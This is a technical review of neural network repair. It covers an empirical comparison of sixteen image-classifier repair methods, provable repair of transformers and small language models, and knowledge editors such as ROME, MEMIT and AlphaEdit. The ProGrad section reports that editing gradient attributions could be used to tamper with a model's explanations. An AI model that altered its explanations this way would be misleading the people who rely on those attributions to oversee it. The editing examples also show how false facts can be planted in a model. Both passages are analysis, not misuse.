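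Published results on neural network repair come from incompatible experiments. For example, one method's developers tested it only on MNIST, and another's only on CIFAR-10. Some researchers also used part of the test data for the repair, or picked the best repaired network by its test score, and either practice can make a method look better than it is. Repair may also damage properties that these papers rarely measure, such as fairness or resistance to attack.

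You et al. found 36 repair methods and tested 16 of them. They excluded one because of its age and 19 because they couldn't reproduce them or adapt them to other networks, even though they rewrote some of the code and had help from several of the original developers.

### The five networks and the division of the images

| Images | Network | Layers | Classes | Accuracy before repair | Images for repair |
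|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | LeNet5 | 8 | 10 | 97.90% | 5,000 |
| UTKFace portraits | FaceNet | 11 | 2 | 90.33% | 1,976 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 42 | 10 | 86.22% | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-10S (part colour, part grey) | ResNet18 | 69 | 10 | 65.54% | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet121 | 249 | 1,000 | 71.70% | 25,000 |

You et al. first reproduced each method's published results, then ran it three times on each network. Methods that needed extra data took it from the repair set. A separate validation set determined which version of the repaired network to keep, and the methods were scored on a test set the same size as the repair set. The data are least well separated for ImageNet, where the validation images came from the training set. The downloaded DenseNet121 had presumably already learned from these images, so they are a poor guide to which repair will work on new ones.

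The study measures accuracy, the repair rate (the share of errors fixed), and the share of test images that the network gets wrong only after repair. It also measures how often small adversarial changes cause the network to make errors, and how much its confidence differs between groups, such as people of different races.

The reported repair rates can't have come from the printed formula, which divides the number of corrected test images by the number of all test images. LeNet5 got 105 of its 5,000 test images wrong, so under it no method could score above 2.1% on MNIST, yet Apricot's reported rate is 73.97%. Dividing by the number of errors instead matches that rate exactly, since three runs contain 315 errors and correcting 233 of them gives 73.97%. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) also defines the repair rate as a share of the original errors.

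The formula for adversarial attacks has the same fault. It gives the share of all images that the network classifies correctly before an attack but incorrectly after it, so the result can't exceed the network's accuracy. On CIFAR-10S, accuracy was 65.54% after repair with GenMuNN, but the reported attack rate is 75%. The formula for new errors fits the reported figures, which are shares of all test images.

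### Results by level

The study by You and colleagues groups the methods by how much of the network they treat as faulty. Whole-model methods retrain or fine-tune all the weights, often on extra or carefully selected images. Layer-level methods change particular layers or attach new structures to them. Neuron-level methods, which include Arachne, CARE and NeuRecover, first look for a small set of neurons or weights responsible for the faults.

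| Level | Methods | Usable results | Errors fixed | Relative change in accuracy | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 6 | 25 of 30 | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Neuron | 8 | 32 of 40 | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |
| Layer | 2 | 6 of 10 | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |

The paper doesn't explain how it calculated these averages. Averaging the results within each dataset and then across datasets reproduces the repair rates for neurons and layers but gives about 17.8% for whole-model methods. The ranking is the same either way.

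Layer-level methods introduced the fewest new errors but still lowered accuracy. The repair rate is a percentage of the network's errors, while the last column is a percentage of all images. If a network is right 90% of the time, fixing 5.99% of its errors corrects about 0.6% of all images, which is less than the 0.94% that become wrong.

Within each level, methods that changed the network more fixed more errors but also introduced more new ones. I-REPAIR, which fine-tunes the weights that most affect the errors, made 4.05% of test images newly wrong, compared with 0.48% for Arachne. Only three methods never lowered accuracy on any network they could handle, and two of them fixed very little. GenMuNN, which mutates suspicious weights, fixed nothing on four of the five networks. VERE, which uses a verifier to guide its changes, ran only on CIFAR-10 and fixed 0.53% of the errors there. The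 third, FSGMix, fine-tunes on mixtures of training images chosen to resemble the failures.

Whole-model methods look safer in the table than they were because the averages leave out five of their 30 tests. In those five, accuracy fell by more than 10%, and You et al. labelled the results "corrupted" without giving scores. Even if each collapse counted as a loss of only 10%, the average change in accuracy would be about −1.5% instead of +0.17%, worse than for neuron-level methods. Leaving these cases out is reasonable when estimating the quality of a repair that someone might use, since an engineer would notice the collapse and keep the old network, but it is misleading when estimating what will happen when someone tries one of these methods on a new network.

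Most of these methods also have the advantage of retraining or fine-tuning on the original training images, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur proposed provable repair partly for cases where those images are no longer available.

Across all levels, You et al. report that methods fixed more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy in only 11 of 63 usable results, ten of which came from whole-model methods. A recount of their results table gives 12 rather than 11. Either way, fewer than one in five results met this modest standard.

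### Failures on larger networks

Nine of the sixteen methods produced a usable result on ImageNet. 3M-DNN, which searches for small weight changes in separate pieces of a network, finished in under a minute on each of the four smaller networks but ran out of memory on DenseNet121. To save computation, You et al. had restricted it to changing one piece per network, so they didn't test the multi-layer repair that Refaeli and Katz designed it for.

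REASSURE, which adds a patch around each faulty input, needs at least three fully connected layers in a row. Only LeNet5 and VGG16 had them. VERE needs a fully connected layer with as many outputs as inputs. NeuRecover compares a network with an earlier copy of itself, but the DenseNet121 download did not include one.

Arachne, which searches for new values for a few weights, ran on ImageNet but fixed only 0.34% of the errors, about 24 of roughly 7,075, and accuracy fell slightly. On MNIST, it fixed 12.7% of the errors.

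Part of the reason may be that the study tested how well each method reduced errors of every kind, whereas Arachne did far better in Sohn and colleagues' own tests when it targeted one frequent type. Arachne may also change too few weights. Ishimoto and colleagues found that it selected only 11 on average in a transformer-based image classifier, and that a version allowed to change at least 236 did far better.

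You et al. conclude that current methods work better on small networks. For example, Apricot, which adjusts the weights after training 20 extra networks on parts of the data, fixed 74% of errors on MNIST but 2.6% on CIFAR-10S, and it ruined the ImageNet network. But the study used a different network for each image dataset, so we can't separate the effect of network size from that of task difficulty.

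An earlier comparison did vary network size on the same images. *AIREPAIR* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presented a platform for running several repair tools and tested one of them, Apricot, on networks with 18, 34 and 50 layers. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy rose by 9.0, 13.7 and 11.2 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, it fell by 2.7, 0.4 and 3.4 points. Neither set of results worsens steadily with depth, and the choice of images mattered far more than depth did. The CIFAR-100 networks started at only 44% to 47% accuracy, so much of their gain may have come from additional training, which would have helped any such network.

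The evidence that fine-tuning scales better is somewhat stronger. On ImageNet, FSGMix, DeepRepair and HUDD, which fine-tune or retrain on selected or altered images, fixed more errors than the search methods without lowering accuracy. These three took 12 to 35 hours, while Arachne took nearly eight hours to fix its two dozen images.

### A machine-learning method among the sixteen

Editable Training, the method from *Editable Neural Networks*, came from machine learning rather than software engineering. It trains a network so that later corrections are easy to make and do little damage to its behavior on other inputs. You et al. classed it as a whole-model repair method and tested it under the same protocol as the others.

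Editable Training fixed more errors than most of the methods, but it also introduced more than most. The paper reports that it repaired 36.49% of errors and caused about 12% of test images to be newly misclassified. These figures match the CIFAR-10S results. The CIFAR-10S network started with 3,446 errors on 10,000 test images, so Editable Training fixed roughly 1,250 of them and introduced about as many, leaving accuracy almost unchanged at 65.5%.

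The run took 323 hours on CIFAR-10S and 78 hours on MNIST. Accuracy collapsed on UTKFace, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The study doesn't establish whether the method itself or its adaptation to new networks caused this. The study used each method's published settings where possible and searched for new ones where a retraining method had to be adapted.

The protocol also suits Editable Training poorly. The method's training takes a lot of computation, but it is meant to prepare a network for many quick edits later, so that computation could be spread over all of them. The study counted all of it toward a single round of repair and didn't measure how well later edits worked.

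### Side effects beyond accuracy

No method was in the best group on every measure. HUDD, which retrains on images similar to typical failures, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10S by 5%, but it made the networks easier to attack in every test. Apricot and Editable Training reduced the success of attacks on LeNet5 by 70% and 80%, respectively.

Smaller differences in the attack results are unreliable. GenMuNN did not change which CIFAR-10S images the network classified correctly, yet the table shows the network as 2.75% easier to attack. The reported changes imply that the attack rate before repair was about 73% for GenMuNN and 88% for Editable Training, although both started from the same network. The 24% improvement reported for Editable Training on CIFAR-10S may therefore be much too high.

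The fairness results look large mainly because they are reported as relative changes. INNER, which trains suspect neurons to produce normal features, narrowed the racial gap in confidence on UTKFace by 34%, but this was a drop from only about 0.020 to 0.013. In the worst case, 3M-DNN widened a gap by 44%.

You et al. also tried to limit the damage from repair by running the original and repaired networks together, for example by averaging their confidence in each class. On the face classifier repaired by Apricot, this reduced the new errors, the racial gap and the success of attacks, while accuracy stayed fairly high. However, both networks have to process every image.

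### Unseen errors and guaranteed answers

The list of 36 methods includes PRDNN and APRNN, but neither is among the sixteen tested. You et al. chose 3M-DNN and REASSURE as the more adaptable of eleven layer-level methods. REASSURE then ran on only two of the five networks, whereas Tao et al. had already used APRNN on large ImageNet classifiers. The layer-level averages therefore rest on six results from two methods and are weak evidence about repair by linear programming.

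All five tasks were image classification, and a fault always meant a wrong label. You et al. deliberately left out backdoors and unfairness because they need different tests. Sun et al. built CARE for those faults. Ordinary errors on ImageNet have many causes rather than a single hidden rule, so CARE's poor results here don't contradict its success against backdoors. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* compares methods on backdoors, and its tool, SHARPEN, scored up to 10.56% higher than INNER on a measure that combines repair with accuracy.

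The measure of success matters even more for provable repair. The study reports how many errors each method fixed in the unseen test set, which measures generalization, but not how many it fixed in the repair set, which is close to efficacy. A lookup table would fix every error in the repair set and none in the test set. A low repair rate on the test set is a good reason not to use a method to improve a classifier in general, but it isn't evidence that the method breaks its guarantee.

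Repair methods with guarantees can also have high repair rates. Ishimoto and colleagues tested PRoViT, a provable method for image transformers, on one type of error at a time. Its linear program finished within 30 minutes in 13 of 18 tests. In those 13, PRoViT fixed about as many unseen errors as the team's own search method, which averaged 74.7% over all 18.

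## Repair methods reach transformers and language models, 2023 to 2026

Most networks in the earlier experiments were small or were image classifiers of an older design. Since 2023, researchers have also tried to repair transformers, the design behind current language models and many image classifiers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image) and represents each one as a vector, or list of numbers. A stack of similar layers then updates these vectors. Nearly all the provable methods leave this stack unchanged and modify only the last layer or the one before it.

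### What in a transformer blocks the earlier methods

The main obstacle is attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. Let xᵢ be the vector for token i, and let Q, K and V be weight matrices. Apart from a constant scaling factor, attention computes:

sᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ)

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼVxⱼ

The first line is not piecewise linear, because it multiplies activations together. If each token were a single number and every weight were 1, a token with value x would have a score of x² with itself. The second line, softmax, is not piecewise linear either, because it uses exponentials. The same is true of layer normalisation, another standard step, which divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries.

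The corner argument behind PRDNN and APRNN needs regions where the network is affine, so it doesn't apply to transformers with softmax attention. Repairing a single input is also hard. A change to Q or K passes through the softmax, so its effect isn't linear. A change to V alone has a linear effect on the attention layer's output, but the next layer is nonlinear.

Size is also a problem. In ViT-B/16, an image transformer with about 86 million parameters, a typical feed-forward matrix has 768 × 3,072 entries, so a linear program that repairs the whole matrix must solve for about 2.4 million unknowns.

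If only the last layer changes, the repair problem is again a linear program, as it was for Goldberger and colleagues in 2020. This is because the frozen layers turn each input into a fixed final vector, however complicated their calculation. But such a repair can only reweight features that the model already computes. If two inputs have the same final vector but need different labels, no change to the last layer can correct both.

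### PRoViT: thousands of images through the last layer

Repairing even just the last layer can be too large a problem for the standard linear program. ViT-B/16 has 1,000 labels and a final vector of 768 numbers, so the program has 769,000 unknowns and needs 999 comparisons per image. Nawas, Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (2024), found that the program ran out of memory with more than 700 images.

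Their method, PRoViT, changes only the weights and biases of labels that occur in the repair set. Suppose a foggy picture of a traffic light gets scores of 2 for "traffic light", 3 for "street sign" and 5 for "castle", and the repair set contains only traffic lights and street signs. PRoViT leaves the castle score at 5. It requires the new traffic-light score to exceed both the new street-sign score and 5, the highest score before the repair. Those two conditions guarantee the right answer without a separate comparison for each label outside the repair set.

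The second condition can be stricter than necessary. If "street sign" had held the highest score, lowering that score might have been enough, but PRoViT would still require the traffic-light score to exceed its old value. PRoViT can therefore miss a repair, though any repair it returns is correct on every listed image.

With 700 images, the smaller program took 261 seconds and the standard one took 28,115. PRoViT also completed a repair for 2,000 images in 1,423 seconds, and this repair lowered accuracy on standard photographs by 0.12 percentage points.

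PRoViT has two other variants. One fine-tunes the last layer until the network classifies every repair image correctly. The other fine-tunes it for one round and then runs the linear program if any errors remain. The table compares all three variants with fine-tuning the whole network. The model is ViT-L/32, which has about 307 million parameters. Each cell gives drawdown and generalization in percentage points, then the time.

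| Repair set | Linear program | Fine-tuned last layer | Both | Fine-tuned whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 images, 4 labels | 0.01 / 43.8 / 440 s | 0.22 / 53.4 / 537 s | 0.08 / 49.1 / 541 s | 76.8 / 24.7 / 8,502 s |
| 10,000 images, 20 labels | 0.02 / 31.7 / 3,095 s | 3.24 / 36.2 / 3,960 s | 0.74 / 37.8 / 3,576 s | over 20,000 s |

Fine-tuning the whole network reduced its accuracy to about 0.2%. This was a weak baseline because the network was trained on images with only four labels until it classified them all correctly, with nothing to preserve its accuracy on the other 996 labels. Fine-tuning only the last layer was a stronger baseline, and it generalized better than the linear program on both repair sets. On the larger set, however, the linear program did far less damage, and combining the two methods generalized best.

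The 2,000 images in the repair sets show only 20 scenes. Nawas and colleagues made 500 images per label from five photographs, by adding fog, frost, snow or extra brightness at five strengths and rotating the results. The generalization test is more demanding, because it uses 45 other photographs per label. But all of its images belong to the repaired labels, and the drawdown test uses only clear pictures. Neither test would show whether a repaired network had started to misclassify foggy pictures of other things as traffic lights.

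Last-layer repair worked less well on older designs. With the same 2,000 images, the linear program lowered accuracy by 11.3 points on ResNet152 and 1.0 on VGG19. Fine-tuning the last layer lowered it by 78 points on ResNet152 and 56 on VGG19. Nawas and colleagues leave the reason for this difference to future work.

### PREPARED: small neighbourhoods of sentences

PRoViT's proof covers a finite list of images. Tao and Thakur proved a property of a transformer for infinitely many inputs, using PREPARED, which puts bounds on a network's outputs into a linear program. They repaired a 12-layer BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. BERT is a transformer that processes text but doesn't generate it.

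Sentences don't vary continuously, so the specification used a small box around the numbers that represent each sentence's words and required the right label everywhere in that box. DeepT, a verifier for transformers, calculated how far changes within the box could move the values entering the last layer, and PREPARED then changed only that layer. Tao and Thakur also tried changing up to three layers, but changing only the last one worked best.

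The table compares PREPARED with APRNN and with the DL2 loop from the earlier tests, now using DeepT as its verifier.

| Method | Proved at radius 0.0001 (of 66) | Accuracy | Time | Proved at radius 0.0005 (of 26) | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 84.1% | – | 25 | 84.1% | – |
| PREPARED | 66 | 83.5% | 981 s | 26 | 82.4% | 326 s |
| APRNN | 61 | 83.5% | 6 s | 23 | 81.3% | 5 s |
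| Loop with DL2 | 52 | 83.0% | 12,108 s | 23 | 79.7% | 5,610 s |

Only PREPARED proved every sentence, but the original model already had proofs for 60 of the 66 sentences at the smaller radius and 25 of the 26 at the larger one (24 according to the paper's text). Some of the remaining sentences may also have been safe, because DeepT can fail to prove a true property. The repair sets also contain only sentences that DeepT could handle at each radius. Boxes this small are unlikely to contain the numbers for any other word, so the proof probably doesn't protect the model against replacing "good" with "decent".

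### ProGrad: proofs about gradients

*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) introduced ProGrad, which made the first provable repairs of Llama and Qwen models. ProGrad constrains a model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in its input. Researchers use these gradients to estimate which words influenced an answer.

For a transformer, ProGrad again relies on the last layer. Let h(x) be the final vector for input x, and let w hold the last-layer weights for one possible answer. The answer's score is w · h(x), and its gradient is:

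∂(w · h(x))/∂x = w · ∂h(x)/∂x

The frozen layers fix ∂h(x)/∂x, which can be calculated in advance. The gradient is therefore linear in w, and a linear program can enforce limits on it. ProGrad can also edit the last several layers of a network if they are ordinary ReLU layers, by holding each unit on or off as APRNN does.

The language-model experiment used Integrated Gradients, a method that assigns each word a share of the credit for an answer. It starts from an empty baseline input x₀, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the gradients along the way:

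IG(x) = (x − x₀) × average of the gradients between x₀ and x

The multiplication is separate for each entry. ProGrad approximates the average with 25 points, and a weighted sum of linear expressions is still linear.

Tao and Thakur edited Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B using film-review sentences that these models misclassified but larger models from the same families classified correctly. They scaled the attributions to range from 0 to 1, and the specification required each word's attribution to be within 0.05 of the larger model's for 100 sentences, or within 0.1 for 200. They changed only the final matrix, which converts the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

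| Model | Sentences | Words within tolerance before | After | Validation accuracy before | After | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | 25% | 100% | 60.6% | 60.7% | 9 min |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 200 | 38% | 100% | 60.6% | 59.6% | 10 min |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 27% | 100% | 85.9% | 88.2% | 28 min |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 200 | 36% | 100% | 85.9% | 88.1% | 32 min |

Two standard fine-tuning methods brought at most 67% of the words within tolerance. Tao and Thakur chose the settings for these methods by how well the results matched the attributions, which often left accuracy near 50%, no better than guessing between two labels.

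Constraining a model's gradients does not determine its output. The functions y = 2x − 1 and y = 2x + 1 have the same gradient everywhere, but at x = 0 the first is negative and the second is positive, so they would give different labels if the sign decided the label. Integrated Gradients come closer to determining the output, because the attributions add up to the change in the answer's score between the baseline and the input. But scaling them from 0 to 1 discards that total, and the specification does not constrain the competing answer's score, so a model could satisfy every constraint and still classify a positive review as negative.

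ProGrad's linear program could also constrain the model's answers, but this experiment constrained only the attributions. The results don't include how many of the 100 or 200 sentences the edited models classified correctly. Tao and Thakur warn that someone could use the method to tamper with a model's explanations.

### One layer further in

*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs the second-to-last layer of BERT and of DistilBERT, a smaller version, because the final layer of a two-class model has only two rows of weights, which may be too few to satisfy many requirements at once. The second-to-last layer has 768 × 768 weights, and an activation function follows it.

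The activation function makes the problem nonlinear, so WARP approximates its effect linearly near the current weights. It then solves a quadratic program that minimises the sum of the squared weight changes under linear constraints. The approximation is inexact, so WARP recalculates it after each change and repeats until every repaired sentence is classified correctly by a set margin.

WARP offers three guarantees, which rest on different grounds:

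- Every repaired sentence gets the right label. This is exact if the loop finishes, because the loop checks the actual model before it stops.
- A second list of sentences keeps its old labels by a set margin. This depends on the approximation. In one test, 14 of 800 sentences ended slightly below the margin, though all 800 kept their labels.
- The label stays the same within a certain distance of each repaired sentence. The distance applies to the vector entering the repaired layer, so it doesn't translate directly into changes of wording.

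Hsu and colleagues repaired model errors on about 105 sentences that attackers had altered to fool a sentiment classifier, and on about 50 for textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). The table gives accuracy on ordinary sentences, then on altered sentences outside the repair set.

| Model and task | Original | WARP | Fine-tuning the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, sentiment | 98.2% / 22.3% | 91.4% / 69.0% | 97.5% / 56.7% |
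| BERT, sentiment | 98.5% / 23.2% | 92.7% / 64.7% | 98.0% / 60.0% |
| DistilBERT, entailment | 99.2% / 37.4% | 83.8% / 44.1% | 97.0% / 32.3% |
| BERT, entailment | 99.0% / 39.3% | 86.2% / 47.9% | 99.0% / 40.6% |

WARP generalized best to new altered sentences but lost 6 to 15 points on ordinary ones. On entailment, which has two possible answers, the repaired models still did worse on altered sentences than random guessing would on a balanced set.

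The results don't establish that it was necessary to repair an inner layer instead of the final one. To keep the optimization problem small, Hsu and colleagues restricted each change to a combination of two fixed directions. By the paper's formula, this leaves 2 × 768 unknowns, the same as the number of weights in the final layer. The main comparison includes no provable repair of the final layer, so it can't show whether repairing the inner layer worked better.

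### Patching and slicing without a proof

Software engineers have also repaired language models without seeking a proof. *Neuron Patching*, first posted in 2023, presents MINT, a tool for models that write program code. *Neuron Patching* (2023) treats each wrong next token as a separate failure. If the model should have written one token but gives another the highest probability, MINT repairs it as follows:

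1. Score each neuron by its contribution to the output.
2. For each layer, calculate an amount to add to a neuron's parameters, using the way the model's internal vectors encode the meaning of tokens.
3. Patch one neuron after another until the right token comes first or the number of patches reaches a limit.
4. If the limit comes first, restore the original parameters.

The third step checks the model directly, so a successful repair produces the required token in that context, but the check doesn't cover other contexts. A wrong program may need several successive repairs, one for each wrong token. Two correct programs can differ in almost every token, so requiring one particular token may reject good code. Meeting that requirement also doesn't prove that the finished program works.

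*IRepair* (2025) adapts slicing, an older software engineering technique, to language models. A program slice contains only the statements that could affect a chosen result, so a programmer looking for a bug can ignore the rest. *IRepair* looks for the part of a language model most responsible for errors that come from its training data, and repairs that part selectively. Arachne applied the same sequence of fault localisation and repair to image classifiers in 2019. The slice guides the repair but does not prove anything about the repaired model. Dependencies in a program can show that a statement has no effect on a result, whereas almost every weight in a language model has some effect on almost every output.

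### How close the proofs come to generated text

The closest approach so far to a proof about an edited model's own writing appears to be FORGE, from the group behind WARP. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, used it to reduce toxic text about people of different genders. Toxicity has no single right answer to put in a specification, so FORGE builds one for each faulty sentence:

1. Let the model continue a prompt, always choosing the token with the highest score. Stop at the first point where an automatic classifier rates the text above a toxicity threshold.
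2. Remove each of the last five tokens in turn to find the one that contributes most to the rating.
3. Try the model's 30 highest-scoring tokens in that position, and divide them into toxic and acceptable choices.
4. Change the weights so that the best acceptable token outscores the leading toxic ones.
5. Generate the whole text again, and undo the change if the toxicity rating has risen by more than 0.02.

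FORGE can make the change in the fourth step in either of two ways. The first solves a quadratic program on the final matrix. Its constraints are exact, unlike WARP's, because no activation function follows that matrix. The second adapts the knowledge editor AlphaEdit to change feed-forward layers in the middle of the model. It gives no proof about individual token scores, but including it allows a rare direct comparison between network repair and knowledge editing.

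Hsu and colleagues used 42 prompts to repair five models with up to about 3 billion parameters, then tested the models on 1,886 other prompts. They measured bias as the differences in average toxicity between groups. Each cell in the table below gives the reduction in bias, then the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

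| Model | Quadratic program | Adapted AlphaEdit | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 72% / 7% | 94% / 3% | 77% / 27% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% / 7% | 78% / 0.4% | 58% / 108% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% / 6% | 78% / 0.1% | 57% / 21% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80% / 20% | 99.5% / 20% | −7% / 69% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% / 12% | 99% / 11% | 21% / 188% |

The method without token-level proofs reduced bias more on three of the five models and raised perplexity less on all five. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the better choice depends on where in a model the toxicity arises. They tested this by switching off layers in two of the models, which is too few to establish a pattern. The quadratic program did better on Qwen2.5-3B, whose most influential layers were near the output, while AlphaEdit did better on Llama-3.2-1B, whose most influential layers were about two-thirds of the way through.

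Solving the quadratic program guarantees that, after one particular piece of text, one acceptable token scores higher than a short list of toxic ones. It doesn't guarantee that the acceptable token scores highest in the whole vocabulary, or that the rest of the sentence is harmless. The proof also assumes that the vector entering the final matrix doesn't change. GPT-2 and the small Llama and Qwen models normally use the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so each use needs its own copy of the matrix before a repair. Otherwise the repair would also change the vectors that the proof treats as fixed.

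FORGE's other guarantee covers complete texts, but it is weak. Each accepted change may raise the toxicity rating by up to 0.02, and FORGE allows up to 15 changes per prompt. The rating can therefore rise by a total of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, three times the 0.1 threshold that triggers a repair. FORGE enforces the limit by generating the text again and checking its rating, so the guarantee applies only to prompts in the repair set and depends on the classifier's accuracy. The large reductions on the 1,886 test prompts are empirical results without a formal guarantee.

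A stronger guarantee would first need a better specification. Tao and Thakur give chatbot safety as an example of a property that may be difficult or impossible to define formally, and PREPARED requires a formal definition.

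## How repair compares with knowledge editing in guarantees and scale

AlphaEdit, which FORGE adapts, is one of a family of knowledge editors that treat a model layer as a memory and rewrite its entries. These editors, like provable repair, solve an optimisation problem over a weight matrix, so we can compare what each approach minimises and what it guarantees.

### Rewriting one entry in a memory

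The family began with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues built mainly to study how GPT models store facts (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). To find where a fact is stored, they added noise to the subject's name and then restored one internal vector at a time. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in a middle layer at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points.

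ROME therefore edits a matrix W in a middle feed-forward layer. The input to W at the last token of the subject's name is the key, k, and the output Wk is the value. To make a model answer that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME works in three steps:

1. Run the model on "Space Needle" after several short random texts, and average the resulting keys to get k*.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the output of W. An extra term in the loss discourages changes to what the model takes the Space Needle to be.
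3. Change W so that it maps k* to v*, while disturbing its outputs on other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer already handles and V their values, and assume that W minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². Under that assumption, adding a change D to W raises the error by exactly:

‖DK‖² = trace(DCDᵀ), where C = KKᵀ

This quantity is also the total squared change in the layer's outputs on the stored keys, so it measures disturbance even if the assumption fails. ROME minimises it subject to (W + D)k* = v*. Each row d of D gives a separate problem: minimise dCdᵀ subject to d · k* = r, where r is the matching entry of v* − Wk*. The method of Lagrange multipliers shows that d must be a multiple of C⁻¹k*, and the constraint determines which multiple. Putting the rows back together gives:

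W_new = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Nobody has a list of the keys a model learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 keys the model produces on Wikipedia text. They calculate C once and reuse it. An edit to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) takes about two seconds.

### Small changes and harmless changes

A two-by-two example shows how this differs from repair. Suppose W is the identity matrix and the layer already stores two keys, (2, 0) and (0, 1), so C = diag(4, 1). The new key k* = (1, 1) currently maps to (1, 1) and should map to v* = (2, 1). Only the first row of W has to change, and the changes to its two weights must add up to 1.

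Here C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1) and k*ᵀC⁻¹k* = 1.25, so ROME adds 0.2 to the first weight and 0.8 to the second. The first row goes from (1, 0) to (1.2, 0.8). The table compares this edit with three others that also produce the required value.

| Change to the first row | ℓ₁ size | ℓ∞ size | Output change on (2, 0) | Output change on (0, 1) | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8), from ROME | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
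| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Repair is usually posed as minimising the ℓ₁ or ℓ∞ norm of the weight change. These four edits all have the same ℓ₁ norm, although one disturbs the stored keys five times as much as another. If the first entry of k* were slightly larger than the second, the smallest ℓ₁ repair would put the whole change on the first weight, the most disruptive choice here. Minimising the ℓ∞ norm gives (0.5, 0.5). Neither norm reflects how strongly the outputs for other inputs depend on a weight, which helps explain why some minimal repairs in earlier sections did so much damage.

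Provable repair is compatible with minimising disturbance. Disturbance is a quadratic function of the weight change, so a quadratic program could minimise it under the repair's output constraints. The program would need a sample of ordinary inputs, but no labels for them. Low disturbance at one layer wouldn't prove that the model's other answers stay the same, because later layers can amplify a small difference.

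### From one fact to thousands

ROME edits one fact at a time, and its formula does not preserve earlier edits. In the example, the key (1, −1) originally gave a first output of 1, and the edit lowered this to 0.4. A second ROME edit can restore the output to 1 by changing the row to (1.32, 0.32), but the key from the first edit then gives 1.64 instead of 2. A solver given both requirements together finds the row (1.5, 0.5), which satisfies both.

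Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which inserts many facts together and spreads the change over several layers (six in the model GPT-J). MEMIT replaces ROME's exact equation with a compromise. With new keys K₁, new values V₁ and old keys K₀, it minimises:

‖(W + D)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖DK₀‖²

The first term is the error on the new facts, and the second is the disturbance to the old ones. In the example, the compromise raises the first output from 1 to 1.56 instead of 2. In practice, a constant sets how much weight the old keys receive.

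AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), confines the change to directions that the old keys don't use. It replaces D with DP, where the matrix P removes every component along the old keys, so DPK₀ = 0. It drops the term for old keys and adds penalties for large changes and for disturbing earlier edits. In the two-by-two example, the stored keys already use every direction, so the exact version couldn't make any edit.

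Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the old keys use it, is below 0.01. Real keys still use some of these directions slightly, so the proof that old outputs stay the same holds only approximately in practice. It also covers only a sample of about 100,000 facts. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model's score on facts about related subjects, which the edits should not have changed, fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. This was still the best result among the methods they compared, with MEMIT at 51.6%.

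### What each method guarantees

ROME guarantees that one layer maps a key, k*, to a value, v*, but not that the model gives the intended answer. The search for v* stops after at most 20 steps, even if the model does not yet prefer that answer. Because k* is an average, a real prompt may never produce it exactly.

Rewording the prompt moves the key further from k*. In the two-by-two example, the keys (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1) both have a cosine similarity of 0.92 to k* (identical directions score 1). ROME's edit should add 1 to the first output, but it adds 0.52 for the first key and 0.88 for the second. The edit is more sensitive to changes in the key's second entry because the stored keys use that entry less.

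*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Qwen2.5-7B when several edited facts concern the same subject. Keys for the same fact phrased as a statement, a question and an instruction had cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92. Rewording shifted the edited layer's output by 26.1 on average, but the model could tolerate a shift of only about 23.3 before losing the new answer. Replacing C with the identity matrix, which spreads the edit evenly as (0.5, 0.5) does in the example, reduced the shift to 17.4. For isolated edits the tolerance was about 92.9, so the problem is probably much less serious when each subject has only one edited fact.

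Provable repair constrains the model's output directly. If only the last layer changes, a linear program can require "Paris" to score higher than every other token after a particular prompt. For a longer answer, it can require each correct token to score highest after the prompt and the preceding correct tokens, followed by the token that ends the answer. A model that always picks the highest-scoring token would then produce exactly that answer and stop. The guarantee covers only the prompts included in the linear program, so a question with different wording needs its own constraints.

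If an edited model passes a check on every listed prompt, the edit offers the same certainty about those prompts as a solver-based repair, although only the solver can prove that no change to the chosen layer would work. A proof would have to cover a whole region of inputs to guarantee answers to unlisted wordings.

### Why a box around a sentence doesn't capture paraphrase

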